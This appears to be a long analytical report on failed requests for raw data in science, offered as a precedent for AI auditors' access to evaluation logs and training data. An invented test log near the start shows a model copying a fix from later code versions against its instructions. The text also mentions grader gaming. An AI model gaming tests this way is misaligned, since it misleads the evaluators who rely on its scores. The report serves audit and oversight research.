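# Failed requests for raw data in science, 1962 to 2020, as a precedent for auditors' access to AI training data and evaluation logs

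## Raw data, evaluation logs and the question the record is asked to answer

A scientific paper reports conclusions and the summaries that support them, such as averages, percentages, a graph or a few sample images. The raw data are the individual records from which the researchers computed those results, such as each patient's measurements or each volunteer's answers. Other researchers sometimes ask the authors for these records to check the calculations or try a different analysis. Researchers have counted the outcomes of such requests since 1962, and usually the data are not provided. Some journals have responded by requiring raw data before they review or publish a paper. In 2020 two leading medical journals retracted papers whose data nobody outside one company could inspect.

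Like scientists, developers of artificial intelligence (AI) make claims that rest on unpublished records. Before releasing a model, a company may test whether the model can help someone break into a computer network or make a pathogen, then publish the scores as evidence that it is safe enough to release. An external auditor, a person or body outside the company that checks its claims using some non-public information, has good reason to want the records of those tests and often the model's training data too. We don't yet know whether developers will let auditors see either, but the history of data requests in science offers one way to estimate how likely they are to do so.

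### What a reviewer sees and what an auditor sees

When a scientist submits a paper, the journal's editor usually sends it to a few specialists for peer review. They read the argument, a description of the method, tables and figures, but not normally the records behind them. Space is part of the reason. *Publication of registration studies for veterinary medicine in peer-reviewed academic journals*, which concerns trials of animal medicines, puts the usual limit at 4,000 to 5,000 words, so authors leave out many details that a drug regulator would insist on. Custom is another reason. *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review* (Hamilton, Fraser and colleagues, 2020) surveyed editors in five disciplines and found them mostly willing to pass on a reviewer's request for raw data, though they tended to leave the decision to the author. Many reviewers never ask. One interviewee in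 *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* said, "if the conference is not asking then why should I ask to share?"

What counts as raw varies by field. In the editorial *No raw data, no science*, Miyakawa (2020), editor-in-chief of the journal *Molecular Brain*, asks authors for uncropped images of their western blots (a laboratory test for proteins) and the number measured on each sample. Yet Miyakawa admits that his own laboratory's database of mouse behaviour holds numbers extracted from video, but not the video itself. A requester who receives "the data" can therefore still be missing the original record of the experiment.

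An external auditor of an AI system usually has less access than that. Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call the most common arrangement black-box access, in which the auditor can only send the model questions and observe the answers. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's internal workings. Their term outside-the-box access covers the documents and data around the model, including findings from the company's own tests. According to Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in January 2026, and they rarely if ever received training data.

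An auditor with black-box access can run tests and keep records of them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* mentions thousands of such records from the institute's own automated testing, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages of text. Such records show how a model behaved on the auditor's tests, but not whether the developer properly ran and scored its own tests, which are normally the basis for its published claims.

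### One test item, three logs

An evaluation log is the full record of an AI test run. It contains the prompts, outputs, tool calls (the commands a model uses to operate other software), settings, and the score for each item. The text part of the log is called the transcript, and it may include the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that companies often hide from users. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a log into inputs (everything the model receives before it acts), execution (the loop of reasoning, actions and results) and outputs (the final submission and its grading).

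The table below shows an invented log for a single item in a programming test, in three versions.

| Part of the log | Real solution | Scoring error | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and settings | Repair a function that gives the wrong weekday after 28 February in leap years. Do not consult later versions of the code. Tools: file editor, command line. Limit: 30 steps | The same | The same |
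| First action | Opens the file containing the function | Opens the file containing the function | Lists the project's version history |
| Chain of thought | The day count leaves out 29 February | The weekday comes out one day early, so add one | A later version already contains the repair |
| Second action | Adds the missing day and runs the visible tests | Adds one to every date | Copies the repair |
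| Submission | Working code | Code that is now wrong in ordinary years | Working code |
| Grading | 12 hidden tests run, 12 passed | Test program crashes: 0 tests run, 0 failures, which the grader counts as a pass | 12 hidden tests run, 12 passed |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A reader of the company's report sees only the bottom row, probably averaged with many other items. An auditor who also received the submissions and the grading records could catch the scoring error, but could not tell the real solution from the copied one without reading the intermediate steps.

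CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses the term "solution contamination" when a model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, and "grader gaming" when it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to earn a high mark without doing the task as intended. Kirgis and colleagues list real cases of both, including models that found later versions of the code through the project's history.

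Scores can also be too low, and this may be the more serious error for safety claims, because failure is the reassuring result in a test of dangerous abilities. A model may fail because it lacks the ability, because a tool broke, or because it refused the task and the grader marked the refusal as a wrong answer. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that full test reports and transcripts could reveal whether a model did poorly because of a real limit or inadequate testing.

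Training data are the text, images, tasks and feedback a developer uses to train a model. Auditors could use them to check whether the model was trained on the test questions. An evaluation log may not show this, because a memorised answer can look just like a reasoned one. Auditors could also see how much material on hazardous subjects got past the developer's filters.

The precedent from science fits evaluation logs better than training data. Evaluation logs are raw data in the ordinary sense, because the published scores come from them. Training data are more like what scientists call materials, the things they use to run an experiment. In *The Peer Reviewers' Openness Initiative*, Morey, Chambers and colleagues (2016) treat data and materials separately and note that much less is known about researchers' willingness to share materials.

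### Four ways of asking

How an outsider asks for data affects what the holder loses by refusing. A data request is a private request to an author or company for the records behind a published result. It arrives after publication, when the author already has the credit, may have moved on to another project, and risks little by ignoring a letter. The release rate is the share of requests that gave the requester usable data. It should be reported with its denominator, because a rate based on all letters sent will be lower than one based only on letters answered.

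A journal can instead set a data-sharing policy for the papers it publishes. Some policies only encourage sharing, some require authors to share data on request, and others require them to deposit the data in a public repository. Many journals ask for a data availability statement, which says whether and how readers can obtain a paper's data. The Center for Open Science's *New preprint introduces major update to the TOP Guidelines* describes increasingly strict standards of this kind for journals. Authors meet the lowest level by stating whether the data are available, even if they are not. The next level requires them to deposit the data and cite the deposit, and the highest requires someone independent of the authors to certify it.

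Under a condition of review, reviewers do not assess a paper, or a safety claim, until they have its underlying data. *Let referees see the data* (2016), an editorial in *Scientific Data*, explains that the journal tests the links to the data before any referee receives the manuscript. Morey and colleagues proposed that reviewers impose a similar condition themselves. Signatories promised that from 1 January 2017 they would give no full review to a manuscript whose authors had neither posted their data nor publicly justified withholding them. Authors who refuse to meet such a condition do not get the review they wanted, although they can still submit the paper to a less demanding journal.

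Compelled access rests on a statute, a regulator or a court, and drug approval is the familiar example. Turner (2005), in *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, describes how companies submit trial data to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose own physicians and scientists check the original study plan to make sure the company did not change its hypothesis after seeing the results. A company that wants to sell in the United States cannot choose a less demanding regulator.

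Auditors of AI developers mostly work under a different arrangement, negotiated access, which the developer grants by agreement and can limit or withdraw. This is true even of embedded evaluators, who work on the developer's premises and systems. Negotiated access often comes before a model's release, which is also when a condition of review would apply. But if the developer can release the model whether or not an auditor has seen the logs, it risks little more by refusing access than a scientist does by ignoring a letter asking for data.

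### Release in confidence and release to the public

Evaluation logs can be shared with auditors without being made public. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from a Canadian government department, recommends different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight organisations, and the system's developer. Some reasons for withholding material are hard to dispute. A transcript of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows others how to repeat it, and test questions that appear online may end up in the training data of later models, which spoils the test. Companies also worry about trade secrets and users' privacy.

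Confidential release addresses many of these concerns. Charnock and colleagues list the usual tools, including non-disclosure agreements, on-site reading rooms and accounts that expire. Brundage and colleagues would send the auditor's full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and give outsiders a summary or a redacted version. In science, Morey and colleagues mention repositories that show data privately to reviewers until the paper appears, and others that admit only vetted researchers, which suits records of rare genetic disorders that might identify a patient.

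Confidential release must count as release in a forecast about auditors. A developer has granted the request if it shows every relevant log to one auditor and none to the public, but not if it only posts a few chosen transcripts on its website.

### Where a request can fail

In the simplest failure, the data holder never replies. A holder may also refuse, with or without a reason; one author told Miyakawa that the records had turned out to contain novel information. A holder may say the data are lost, perhaps because a hard disk broke, and an outsider can seldom tell whether this is true. Data may also arrive incomplete or inconsistent with the paper. Miyakawa describes authors who supplied a single sample for a condition that should have had several, and others whose records did not match the results in their manuscripts.

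Incomplete logs are a particular hazard in AI testing. Kirgis and colleagues note that the instructions a model received may be split among the test, the software around the model and the model provider's system, so it takes work to reconstruct what the model saw. Missing instructions can change how a reader judges the result. In the invented example, a reader without them could not know that consulting later versions of the code broke the rules.

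A request can fail even after the auditor has read everything, if the contract bars the auditor from publishing the findings. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluations almost always run under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that the public rarely sees their terms on publication. A scientist who obtains a colleague's data by letter can normally publish a reanalysis, so release rates from science don't measure whether findings can be published, which is what matters in an audit.

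### The forecasting question

When external auditors ask leading AI developers in 2027 and 2028 for the evaluation logs behind safety claims the developers have published, what share of the requests will end with the auditor getting usable logs? "Leading" can follow the definition that Brundage and colleagues use for frontier AI: general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Logs are usable if they are complete enough to recompute the reported scores and to see how the model produced the results behind them. Confidential access counts, but a summary or a sample chosen by the developer does not. Access to training data needs a separate forecast on the same terms, and so does the chance that an auditor who gets access will be free to publish the findings without the developer's consent.

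Nobody is likely to observe these shares directly, because confidential contracts hide refusals and auditors who expect a refusal may never make a request that could be counted. An estimate therefore has to start from a reference class, a set of past cases whose frequency is used to forecast a new one. Candidates include letters to authors, submissions to strict journals, and the dealings of researchers and regulators with companies that hold data. The choice among them depends largely on what a developer would lose by refusing.

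## Requests for data after publication: what authors sent, from 1962 onward

The first requests covered here came from a graduate student at Iowa State University who needed data for a master's thesis and wrote to 37 authors whose articles had appeared in American Psychological Association (APA) journals between 1959 and 1961. Leroy Wolins, a psychologist there, described the replies in *Responsibility for Raw Data*, a 1962 letter to *American Psychologist* (reposted in 2024 by the blog *Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science*). Thirty-two authors answered. Of these, 21 said they had misplaced, lost or accidentally destroyed their data. Two wanted control over anything Wolins published from their data, and he refused. Nine sent data, or 24% of the 37 contacted.

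The nine authors' data covered 11 analyses. Wolins did not check four of these because their data arrived several months late. (A later retelling mistakenly implies that the four were unfit for analysis.) Three of the other seven contained gross errors, including a miscalculation that made several negligible effects look highly significant. Wolins was uneasy about exposing these errors because authors who had kept and sent their data would be criticized, while those who had "innocently (?)" lost theirs would not.

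### Psychologists asking psychologists

In 1973 Craig and Reese reported 53 similar requests, of which 20 (38%) succeeded. Vanpaemel and colleagues (2015), in *Are We Wasting a Good Crisis?*, describe the material received from those 20 as "data sets or summary analyses", so probably fewer than 38% sent raw data.

In 2005, Jelte Wicherts and three colleagues at the University of Amsterdam made a larger attempt, emailing requests for the data behind all 141 empirical articles in the last two 2004 issues of four APA journals. They wanted to check whether a few extreme values had driven the results. Every author had certified compliance with the APA's ethical principles, under which psychologists do not withhold data from competent colleagues who want to check a published claim. The articles reported 249 studies, and the team thought it could realistically get 90 to 100 datasets. Over six months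 it sent more than 400 emails, some with ethics approvals, signed assurances and full CVs. Thirty-eight authors (27%) sent data, from 64 studies (26%).

By the time Vanpaemel and colleagues repeated the exercise, psychology had gone through a crisis of confidence over findings that other laboratories could not reproduce, and reformers were calling for open data. From November 2013, the team requested the data behind 394 papers published in 2012 in four other APA journals. After the first email, 22% of the authors sent data, and another 16% did so after reminders, for a total of 148 (38%).

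The choice of journals could account for the whole rise from 27% to 38%. Each study covered four journals, with none in common, and the rate ranged from 15% to 41% across journals in the earlier study and from 25% to 48% in the later one.

### Papers that promised their data

*Empirical Study of Data Sharing by Authors Publishing in PLoS Journals* (Savage and Vickers, 2009) tested a more direct promise than a professional code of ethics. The Public Library of Science (PLoS), an open-access publisher, required authors to agree to share data on reasonable request as a condition of publication. Savage requested the data behind ten medical papers in two PLoS journals, for use in master's-level coursework. Four authors refused, and none of them shared data after Vickers, who sat on the editorial board of another PLoS journal, reminded them of the rule. One apologised for not having known about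 it and would otherwise have published elsewhere. Two addresses no longer worked, and most of the remaining authors did not reply. One author asked about the planned analysis and then sent a well-annotated dataset within hours. Because the sample was so small, one success in ten is statistically compatible with a true sharing rate as high as about 45%.

Medical authors did little better, even when their own papers had offered the data. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett (2016), in *Has open data arrived at the British Medical Journal (BMJ)?*, drew a random sample of the journal's research articles from 2009 to 2015 and found 157 that did not already contain their data. Of these, 50 had a data availability statement that offered the data in some form. Rowhani-Farid and Barnett emailed 38 authors, of whom 16 replied and six sent data. The other 12 papers pointed to public or outside sources, from which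 they could download only one dataset without applying for access. In an earlier attempt at the same journal, reported in 2001, Reidpath and Allotey asked 29 researchers for data and received one dataset.

Rowhani-Farid and Barnett ended with seven datasets from 50 papers. They wrote to only 38 authors, all in medicine, though the result is easy to misquote as seven datasets from 50 requests. The figure for Wolins, the earliest of the psychology studies, is 9 of 37, and none of the later ones gives seven of 50 either.

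Krawczyk and Reuben sent 200 emails to economists who had offered readers supplementary material "upon request". 64% replied and 44% sent the material, the highest share in any of these studies. But the material was often an alternative version of a statistical analysis, which is easier to share than raw data and reveals less.

The largest test found one of the lowest rates of sharing. In *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (2022), Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak examined all the articles that 333 open-access BioMed Central journals published in January 2019, and wrote to the authors who had said they would share their data. Of these 1,792 authors, 254 replied and 123 sent data, according to figures Nuijten quotes in *Promised Data Unavailable?*. In *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours* (2023), Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen made 1,634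 requests to authors who had described their data as available upon request. Of these authors, 54% replied, but only 226 (14%) shared some data or said they were willing to, so the share that sent data may be smaller.

Hussey (2025), in *Data is not available upon request*, pursued fewer articles more persistently. All 52 were published from 2018 to 2022 and used the same computer task to measure attitudes that people may not state openly. Hussey contacted at least two co-authors of every article, offered to keep the data private if necessary, and counted what had arrived 60 days after first writing to each author. Authors replied about 43 articles and said they were able and willing to share data for 22. Data arrived for 14, including two whose datasets were already online. One researcher named in a paper as the contact for its data had never had the data.

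Authors who promise in print to share their data on request don't seem more likely to share them than other authors. In Hussey's sample, authors shared data for three of the 18 articles with a promise to share on request (17%) and for eight of the 31 with no data availability statement (26%). Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, obtained data from 42% of authors who had promised them on request and 38% of authors who had not. Neither difference is statistically significant.

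Authors sometimes fail to share data even after making a detailed promise to do so. Nuijten's research group wanted to check a clinical trial, published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2023, that had favoured a mindfulness-based treatment over cognitive behavioural therapy. The authors had said they would put a password-protected version of the data in a university repository, and that after a 12-month embargo anyone could use it "for any purpose". The group first asked for the data in 2025 and received no reply from the authors in nine months of emails. The journal answered that it encourages sharing but could not compel it.

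### Leading journals, famous papers and an open field

Tedersoo and colleagues examined 875 articles from *Nature* and *Science* across nine disciplines and two decades. When critical data were missing, they asked the authors for them, making 310 requests and sending two reminders to those who did not answer. They obtained data in 39% of cases, while 19% of requests were declined and 41% were never answered. The success rate ranged from 28% to 56% across disciplines.

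Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018), in *Populating the Data Ark*, sought the data for 111 of the most-cited recent articles in psychology and psychiatry, hoping to preserve the data in a public archive. They classed the data as unavailable for 76 articles, available with restrictions for 20 and freely available for 15. These totals overstate what the request achieved, because 22 of the 35 available datasets were already in a sharing scheme before it was made. The request produced data for 13 of the other 89 articles (15%). Seventeen of the existing schemes restricted access, and Hardwicke and Ioannidis did not test whether an applicant would be granted it.

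Human genetics has a much stronger custom of sharing. In *Mine, Yours, Ours?*, Milia and colleagues (2012) found that only 23% of datasets on human genetic variation were unpublished. Repeated emails reduced this to 17%, releasing just over a quarter of the missing data. Most of the data shared in that field came from authors who published it without being asked.

Public posting of data makes release rates hard to compare across decades. When willing authors have already posted their data, a researcher who writes only to the rest is asking a more reluctant group. In Wolins's day almost nobody could post data, so the 37 letters reached both willing and unwilling authors. Openness could therefore have increased even if the release rate stayed flat for sixty years. AI auditors are in a position closer to that of 1962, since developers rarely publish full evaluation logs and auditors have to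 request them even from developers who are willing to share.

Hamilton, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing in the medical and health sciences*, brought together 105 studies of sharing in medicine. They pooled the results on public data, but for private requests they give only a range, from 0% to 37%. They also sought the full data from 110 studies of data sharing. The data from 70 were already online, and they requested the rest from the researchers, obtaining complete data for 20 of the remaining 40 studies.

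### Asked, answered, sent

The table gives each study's requests, with two rates calculated from the same successes.

| Study | Authors or papers | Asked | Replied | Sent data | Share of those asked | Share of those who replied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolins, 1962 | Psychology | 37 | 32 | 9 | 24% | 28% |
| Craig and Reese, 1973 | Psychology | 53 | – | 20, some only summaries | 38% | – |
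| Reidpath and Allotey, 2001 | *BMJ* | 29 | – | 1 | 3% | – |
| Wicherts and three colleagues, 2006 | Psychology | 141 | – | 38 | 27% | – |
| Savage and Vickers, 2009 | PLoS medical journals | 10 | 6 | 1 | 10% | 17% |
| Krawczyk and Reuben, 2012 | Economics, supplementary material | 200 | about 128 | about 88 | 44% | 69% |
| Vanpaemel and colleagues, 2015 | Psychology | 394 | 233 | 148 | 38% | 64% |
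| Rowhani-Farid and Barnett, 2016 | *BMJ*, data promised | 38 | 16 | 6 | 16% | 38% |
| Hardwicke and Ioannidis, 2018 | Most-cited psychology and psychiatry | 111 | 80 | 18, including 5 already open | 16% | 23% |
| Tedersoo and colleagues, 2021 | *Nature* and *Science* | 310 | about 182 | about 122 | 39% | 67% |
| Gabelica and colleagues, 2022 | BioMed Central, data promised | 1,792 | 254 | 123 | 7% | 48% |
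| Acciai and colleagues, 2023 | Data promised | 1,634 | 54% | at most 226 | at most 14% | at most 26% |
| Hussey, 2025 | One psychological task | 52 | 43 | 14 | 27% | 33% |

Gabelica and colleagues received 123 datasets, which came from 7% of the authors they asked, or 48% of those who replied. Both percentages are correct, but quoting only the first makes scientists look more secretive than quoting only the second.

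Whether to calculate the sharing rate from all requests or only from those answered depends on why some authors didn't reply. Some never saw the request because it went to an old address or a spam folder. Savage and Vickers lost two of their ten requests that way. If this explained every missing reply, the rate among those who replied would be the better measure of willingness. But Wolins and Hussey each got replies from more than 80% of the people or articles they pursued, and data from only about a quarter. Tedersoo and colleagues got fewer replies, 59%, but more data. It seems that many of the authors who don't reply would refuse if they did. Hardwicke and Ioannidis likewise suspected that the authors who ignored them were less favourable to sharing than those who answered.

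For a requester who needs the data, the right figure is the share of all those asked who sent data, which also fits the definition of a release rate. It needs adjusting before it is applied to AI, because an external auditor usually has a named contact at the company and will rarely lose a request to a dead email address. The mass emails that Gabelica and colleagues sent are a poor model for that relationship, so their 7% is probably too low a starting point.

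A successful request also needs a definition, because a promise is a weak sign that data will come. In two of the journals that Wicherts and his colleagues had approached in 2005, 12 of 49 authors promised to send data later but had sent nothing after six years. Of the authors who did send data to Tedersoo and colleagues, half did so within about two weeks and nearly all within two months, so a requester still waiting after two months can probably treat the request as refused.

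Who asks for data and how they word the request seem to matter less. Krawczyk and Reuben varied the sender's university between New York and Warsaw, and stated the sender's position in only half the emails. Each change had at most a very weak effect. Authors whom Tedersoo's team had already met or worked with sent data slightly more often than strangers, but Hussey's reanalysis included only 12 of them. Krähmer, Schächtele and Schneck asked 1,206 social scientists for research code and varied three aspects of the message, as LMU Munich's *Care to Share?* explains. Sharing was still the exception, and LMU Munich's *New Publication* (2023) reports their conclusion that only large-scale interventions would make code available. A few recipients later told Acciai and colleagues that they had hesitated because the email was so generic, so tailoring a request may still be worthwhile.

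### The reasons authors gave

In 1962 authors usually said the data no longer existed, but they have since given a wider range of reasons. When Tedersoo and colleagues asked 65 authors why they had declined to share data, 29% said they lacked the time to search for it, 28% said they had lost it, 23% raised privacy or legal concerns, and 11% gave no specific answer. Legal objections were more common for recent papers, and lack of time tended to be more common for older ones.

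The 32 authors who refused Hardwicke and Ioannidis gave a different mix of reasons. Twelve said they did not control the data, either because the data were proprietary (seven cases) or because other researchers had produced them. Eight had legal or ethical concerns, and four were preparing their own sharing system. Only three cited a lack of time or resources. Two were still using the data but might share them later, two had lost the data, and one had destroyed them to protect privacy.

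Half of the 16 *BMJ* authors who answered Rowhani-Farid and Barnett attached conditions that were missing from their published statements, such as a contract with their institution, a possible payment or a rule that the data could not leave the university. One author refused because the proposed analysis was not "a reasonable research question".

Some authors still withheld their data after the requester offered to remove the obstacle they had cited, so it was not the only obstacle. Four authors who had promised data on request objected on ethical grounds when Hussey asked for it. Hussey offered to keep the data private and sign any agreement they needed. In three of the four cases, the authors then said the data were lost or stopped replying. Another author told Savage and Vickers that they were too busy. Savage and Vickers offered to wait, and the author answered that it was too much work.

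Hussey took four requests to the data managers at the authors' universities, and three were still under negotiation eight months after the first emails. The proposed terms included the signatures of both universities' presidents and a ban on any analysis except an exact repetition of the published one. A researcher who accepted that ban could check the arithmetic but could not test whether a reasonable change of method would alter the conclusion.

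Authors who decline to share data rarely give fear of exposure as a reason. None of the 69 who explained their refusal to Vanpaemel and colleagues mentioned the risk that someone would find a mistake, but this proves little, since few people would admit to that fear. In *Data Sharing in Psychology*, Houtkoop and colleagues surveyed 600 psychology authors about the barriers to posting data publicly. Respondents mentioned the extra work, the lack of a custom of sharing in their field, and a preference for sharing on request, although such requests often fail.

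Wicherts and his Amsterdam colleagues offered a simpler explanation, that sharing data takes work and brings little or no reward once the paper is out. An author has to find the file, clean it and write a codebook that explains each variable, and a reanalysis can only leave the result as it was or damage it. This fits the numbers better than bad faith does, and it explains why reminders helped Vanpaemel's team and why a published promise to share data made so little difference.

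Some of these obstacles should be smaller for an AI developer. Software produces evaluation logs in a regular format, and a company can keep them without depending on one researcher's laptop. Loss and disorganisation would therefore be less convincing excuses from a company than from an individual researcher. Claims of ownership, confidentiality and legal risk carry over to AI developers more easily than those excuses do, as does the lack of any reward for complying.

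### The loss of data with age

Data also become harder to get as a paper ages. Vines and colleagues (2014), studying papers on plants and animals, estimated that the odds that a dataset still existed, whether or not its authors would share it, fell by 17% for each year since publication. Odds are the chance that a dataset survives divided by the chance that it does not, so this is not a loss of 17% of datasets a year, as later writers often report. If 90% of datasets survive at first, the odds are 9 to 1. A year later the odds are about 7.5 to 1, and 88% survive. After ten years 58% survive, and after twenty years 18% do.

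Tedersoo and colleagues estimated that the availability of data on request fell by 5.9% a year, and contrasted this with the "much less" favourable 17%, although the two numbers measure different things. A steady decline of 5.9% a year halves availability in 11 or 12 years, which is not far from the first decade of the invented example. Hussey cites a 2021 estimate by Minocher and colleagues of six to nine years for the half-life of data.

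Tedersoo's team obtained data for 29% of the papers from 2000 to 2009 on their list and 56% of those from 2010 to 2019. They also report that authors ignored 49% of requests for data from the later papers, which must be a slip for the earlier papers, because 56% and 49% add up to more than 100%. An institution that looks after its own data can do better than individual authors. *EVApeCognition*, a 2026 collection of 18 years of research on great apes at one centre, contains data for 150 of the centre's 246 published studies (61%), although the older data were again harder to recover.

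However, age can't be the main reason for refusal. Wicherts and his colleagues requested data within about a year of publication and got it from only 27% of authors. Age should matter even less for AI developers, provided that auditors ask about current models and companies do not delete the logs.

### Do authors with something to hide hold back?

If authors refuse because their results would not survive a check, the missing data are more worrying than a random loss of the same size. Researchers cannot test for this motive by reanalysing data they do not have, so Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar (2011), in *Willingness to Share Research Data Is Related to the Strength of the Evidence*, looked for errors visible in the published papers.

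Their method uses the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, psychologists call a result significant if its p-value is below .05. They usually print the p-value next to a test statistic and the degrees of freedom, which depend largely on the size of the sample. Anyone can recalculate the p-value from the test statistic and degrees of freedom. If an author reports p = .02 and the recalculated value is .083, the paper contains an error, and a result the author called significant is not significant.

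Wicherts and colleagues checked 1,148 significant results in 49 of the papers from the 2005 requests. Authors had shared data for 21 of these papers and not for the other 28. The two groups had nearly equal numbers of results, but 36 of the 49 reporting errors were in the papers without shared data. Seven papers had an error that made a nonsignificant result appear significant, and none of their authors had shared data. If errors and sharing were unrelated, a split that uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. The evidence was also weaker in the papers without shared data, where 17% of significant p-values fell between .03 and .05, compared with 9% in the other papers.

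This widely known finding has not held up well. Claesen, Vanpaemel and colleagues (2023), in *Data sharing upon request and statistical consistency errors in psychology*, reproduced the original calculations and then analysed the same 49 papers in other reasonable ways. The link between withholding and the number of errors was significant in 24 of 32 versions. They then examined 286 papers from Vanpaemel's requests that contained suitable results. An error that changed a result's significance appeared in 14 of the 178 papers whose authors had withheld data (8%) and in seven of the 108 whose authors had shared them (6%). Papers with shared data had an estimated 17% fewer reporting errors overall, which was not a significant difference, compared with 56% fewer in the original sample. Only seven of 96 alternative analyses found a significant link. Claesen and colleagues also describe three earlier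 studies by Nuijten and others, who compared papers with and without public data and found no convincing link either.

The replication deserves more weight than the original study, though it does not settle the matter. Its sample was almost six times as large, and the original 49 papers came from the two journals whose authors had shared most readily. However, the replication relied on a program, statcheck, to find and recalculate the results, and in an earlier comparison statcheck had detected only about two-thirds of the results that Wicherts and colleagues extracted by hand. The replication's papers also came from different journals and a later year.

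Neither team could detect errors that show up only in the raw data, such as a miscoded variable or participants excluded without mention in the paper. Wolins found gross errors in three of seven analyses, all from authors who had been willing to send their data. A refusal therefore leaves the reliability of a result unknown, and an auditor would be wrong to treat a developer's refusal, on this evidence alone, as a sign that the logs contradict the published scores.

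## Rules that make data a condition of review or publication: what changed when journals enforced them

Editors have more leverage over authors than colleagues who ask for data after publication. As an editor at *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa handled 180 manuscripts between 2017 and September 2019. He returned 41 of them with the decision "Revise before review", which required the authors to supply raw data before the manuscripts went to referees.

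He asked for uncropped western blots with size markers, the value measured for each sample, images of stained tissue and exact p-values. If authors had run many tests, he also asked them to correct for the greater chance of a false positive.

Authors withdrew 21 of the 41 manuscripts without sending any data and resubmitted the other 20. Miyakawa rejected 19 of those because the data were insufficient. The journal sent the remaining one to referees and published it. The release rate was therefore 1 in 41, or 2%, lower than nearly all the rates that researchers have obtained by letter or email.

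Nine of the 19 rejected manuscripts came back with only part of the data or none. The data did not match the reported results in seven, and Miyakawa found duplicated or spliced images in two. Eleven of the 18 manuscripts with western blots lacked size markers or the whole membrane, so nobody could tell what the authors had cropped out. Some manuscripts had more than one of these faults.

Miyakawa asked for data only when the results looked "too beautiful to be true", so the 2% is not an estimate for authors in general. For instance, the error bars were too short for so few samples, or a drug completely abolished an enormous effect. He did not request data for the other 139 manuscripts. An external auditor who requested evaluation logs only for implausible scores would get a similarly unrepresentative release rate.

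### Why a withdrawal does not prove fabrication

Miyakawa suspects that in some of these cases the data never existed, but he also lists innocent explanations. Authors may not have wanted to collect and upload everything, may have hoped to get more papers out of the data, or may have preferred a journal that did not ask for it. He doubts that they were saving the data for more papers, since most of the requested items were images of blots and tissue, which are poor material for another paper. A few authors may instead have objected to the statistical corrections. Even a mismatch between data and results can be a careless mistake.

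Miyakawa had no comparison group. If he had sent the same message to 41 authors whose results looked ordinary, and 20 of them had also withdrawn, the withdrawals would be weak evidence of fabrication. His suspicion would be much better supported if only two had withdrawn. The seven mismatches are better evidence of a problem than the 21 withdrawals, because in those cases an editor compared the records with the claims.

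Miyakawa also polled researchers on Twitter. About 53% of 227 respondents from the life sciences guessed that more than two-thirds of such manuscripts contained fabricated data. Also using a second poll of 56 people, he estimated that at least 52 of the 180 manuscripts contained fabricated data, though he called the estimate rough and casual. It should carry almost no weight, because the respondents had seen none of the manuscripts and because about 2% of scientists in the surveys Miyakawa cites for comparison admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data or results at least once.

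In March 2020 *Molecular Brain* extended its demand for data to all authors, but required them to deposit it before publication rather than before review. Editors can approve exceptions for confidential personal information and third parties' proprietary data.

### The reviewers' pledge and the Storms dispute

Reviewers who signed the Peer Reviewers' Openness Initiative made a similar demand without waiting for journals to change their rules. Morey and colleagues, who designed the initiative, saw a social dilemma in which a scientist who shares data alone spends time and may help competitors, with no guarantee that they will share in return. If enough reviewers demanded openness from everyone, authors who complied would get their reviews sooner.

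A reviewer who has signed the pledge asks the authors, through the editor, whether their data and materials are open. If the authors agree to print a link to them or a reason for withholding them, such as a legal constraint or severe impracticality, the reviewer writes a normal review. Otherwise the reviewer sends a short report that deals only with the lack of openness.

The pledge secures an explanation for missing data more reliably than it secures the data. Signatories do not have to check any analysis, and if there is a dispute over whether a paper meets the terms, they are encouraged to defer to the authors and the editor. Authors can therefore satisfy the pledge with a weak excuse, provided they print it. Morey and colleagues accept this because they think even a bad public reason is useful to other scientists.

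Even so, it soon caused a quarrel. Gert Storms, a psychologist who had helped Vanpaemel request the data behind 394 papers, was a consulting editor of an APA journal. Editage's *Peer reviewer refuses to review after author declines data sharing request* recounts that he told the journal of his new policy, and refused to review a paper after its author declined to share the data. The editor, Robert Greene, replied that this set "a terrible precedent", was unfair to the author and went against APA policy. He asked Storms to leave the editorial board, and Storms refused. Boing Boing's *Psychology journal editor asked to resign for refusing to review papers* (2017) reports that two other editors, Robert Hartsuiker and Marc Brysbaert, told Greene they would quit if Storms had to.

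Nature's *Peer-review activists push psychology journals towards open data* (2017) reported a few hundred signatories. With so few, an editor who disliked the condition could usually send the manuscript to another reviewer. An external auditor who insists on seeing logs has much the same problem if the developer can hire a different auditor.

### Rules that applied to every paper

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the psychology journal *Cognition*. From 1 March 2015, it required authors to make their data public in a reusable form before their article appeared. In *Data availability, reusability, and analytic reproducibility*, Hardwicke, Mathur and colleagues (2018) examined 591 articles, 417 submitted before that date and 174 after. The share with a statement that data were available rose from 25% to 78%.

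Some of that rise might have happened anyway, since psychologists were already becoming more open. To separate the rule from the trend, Hardwicke and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which fits one trend before the rule and another after it and allows a jump between them. If p is the probability that an article has such a statement, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × post + β₃ × time × post

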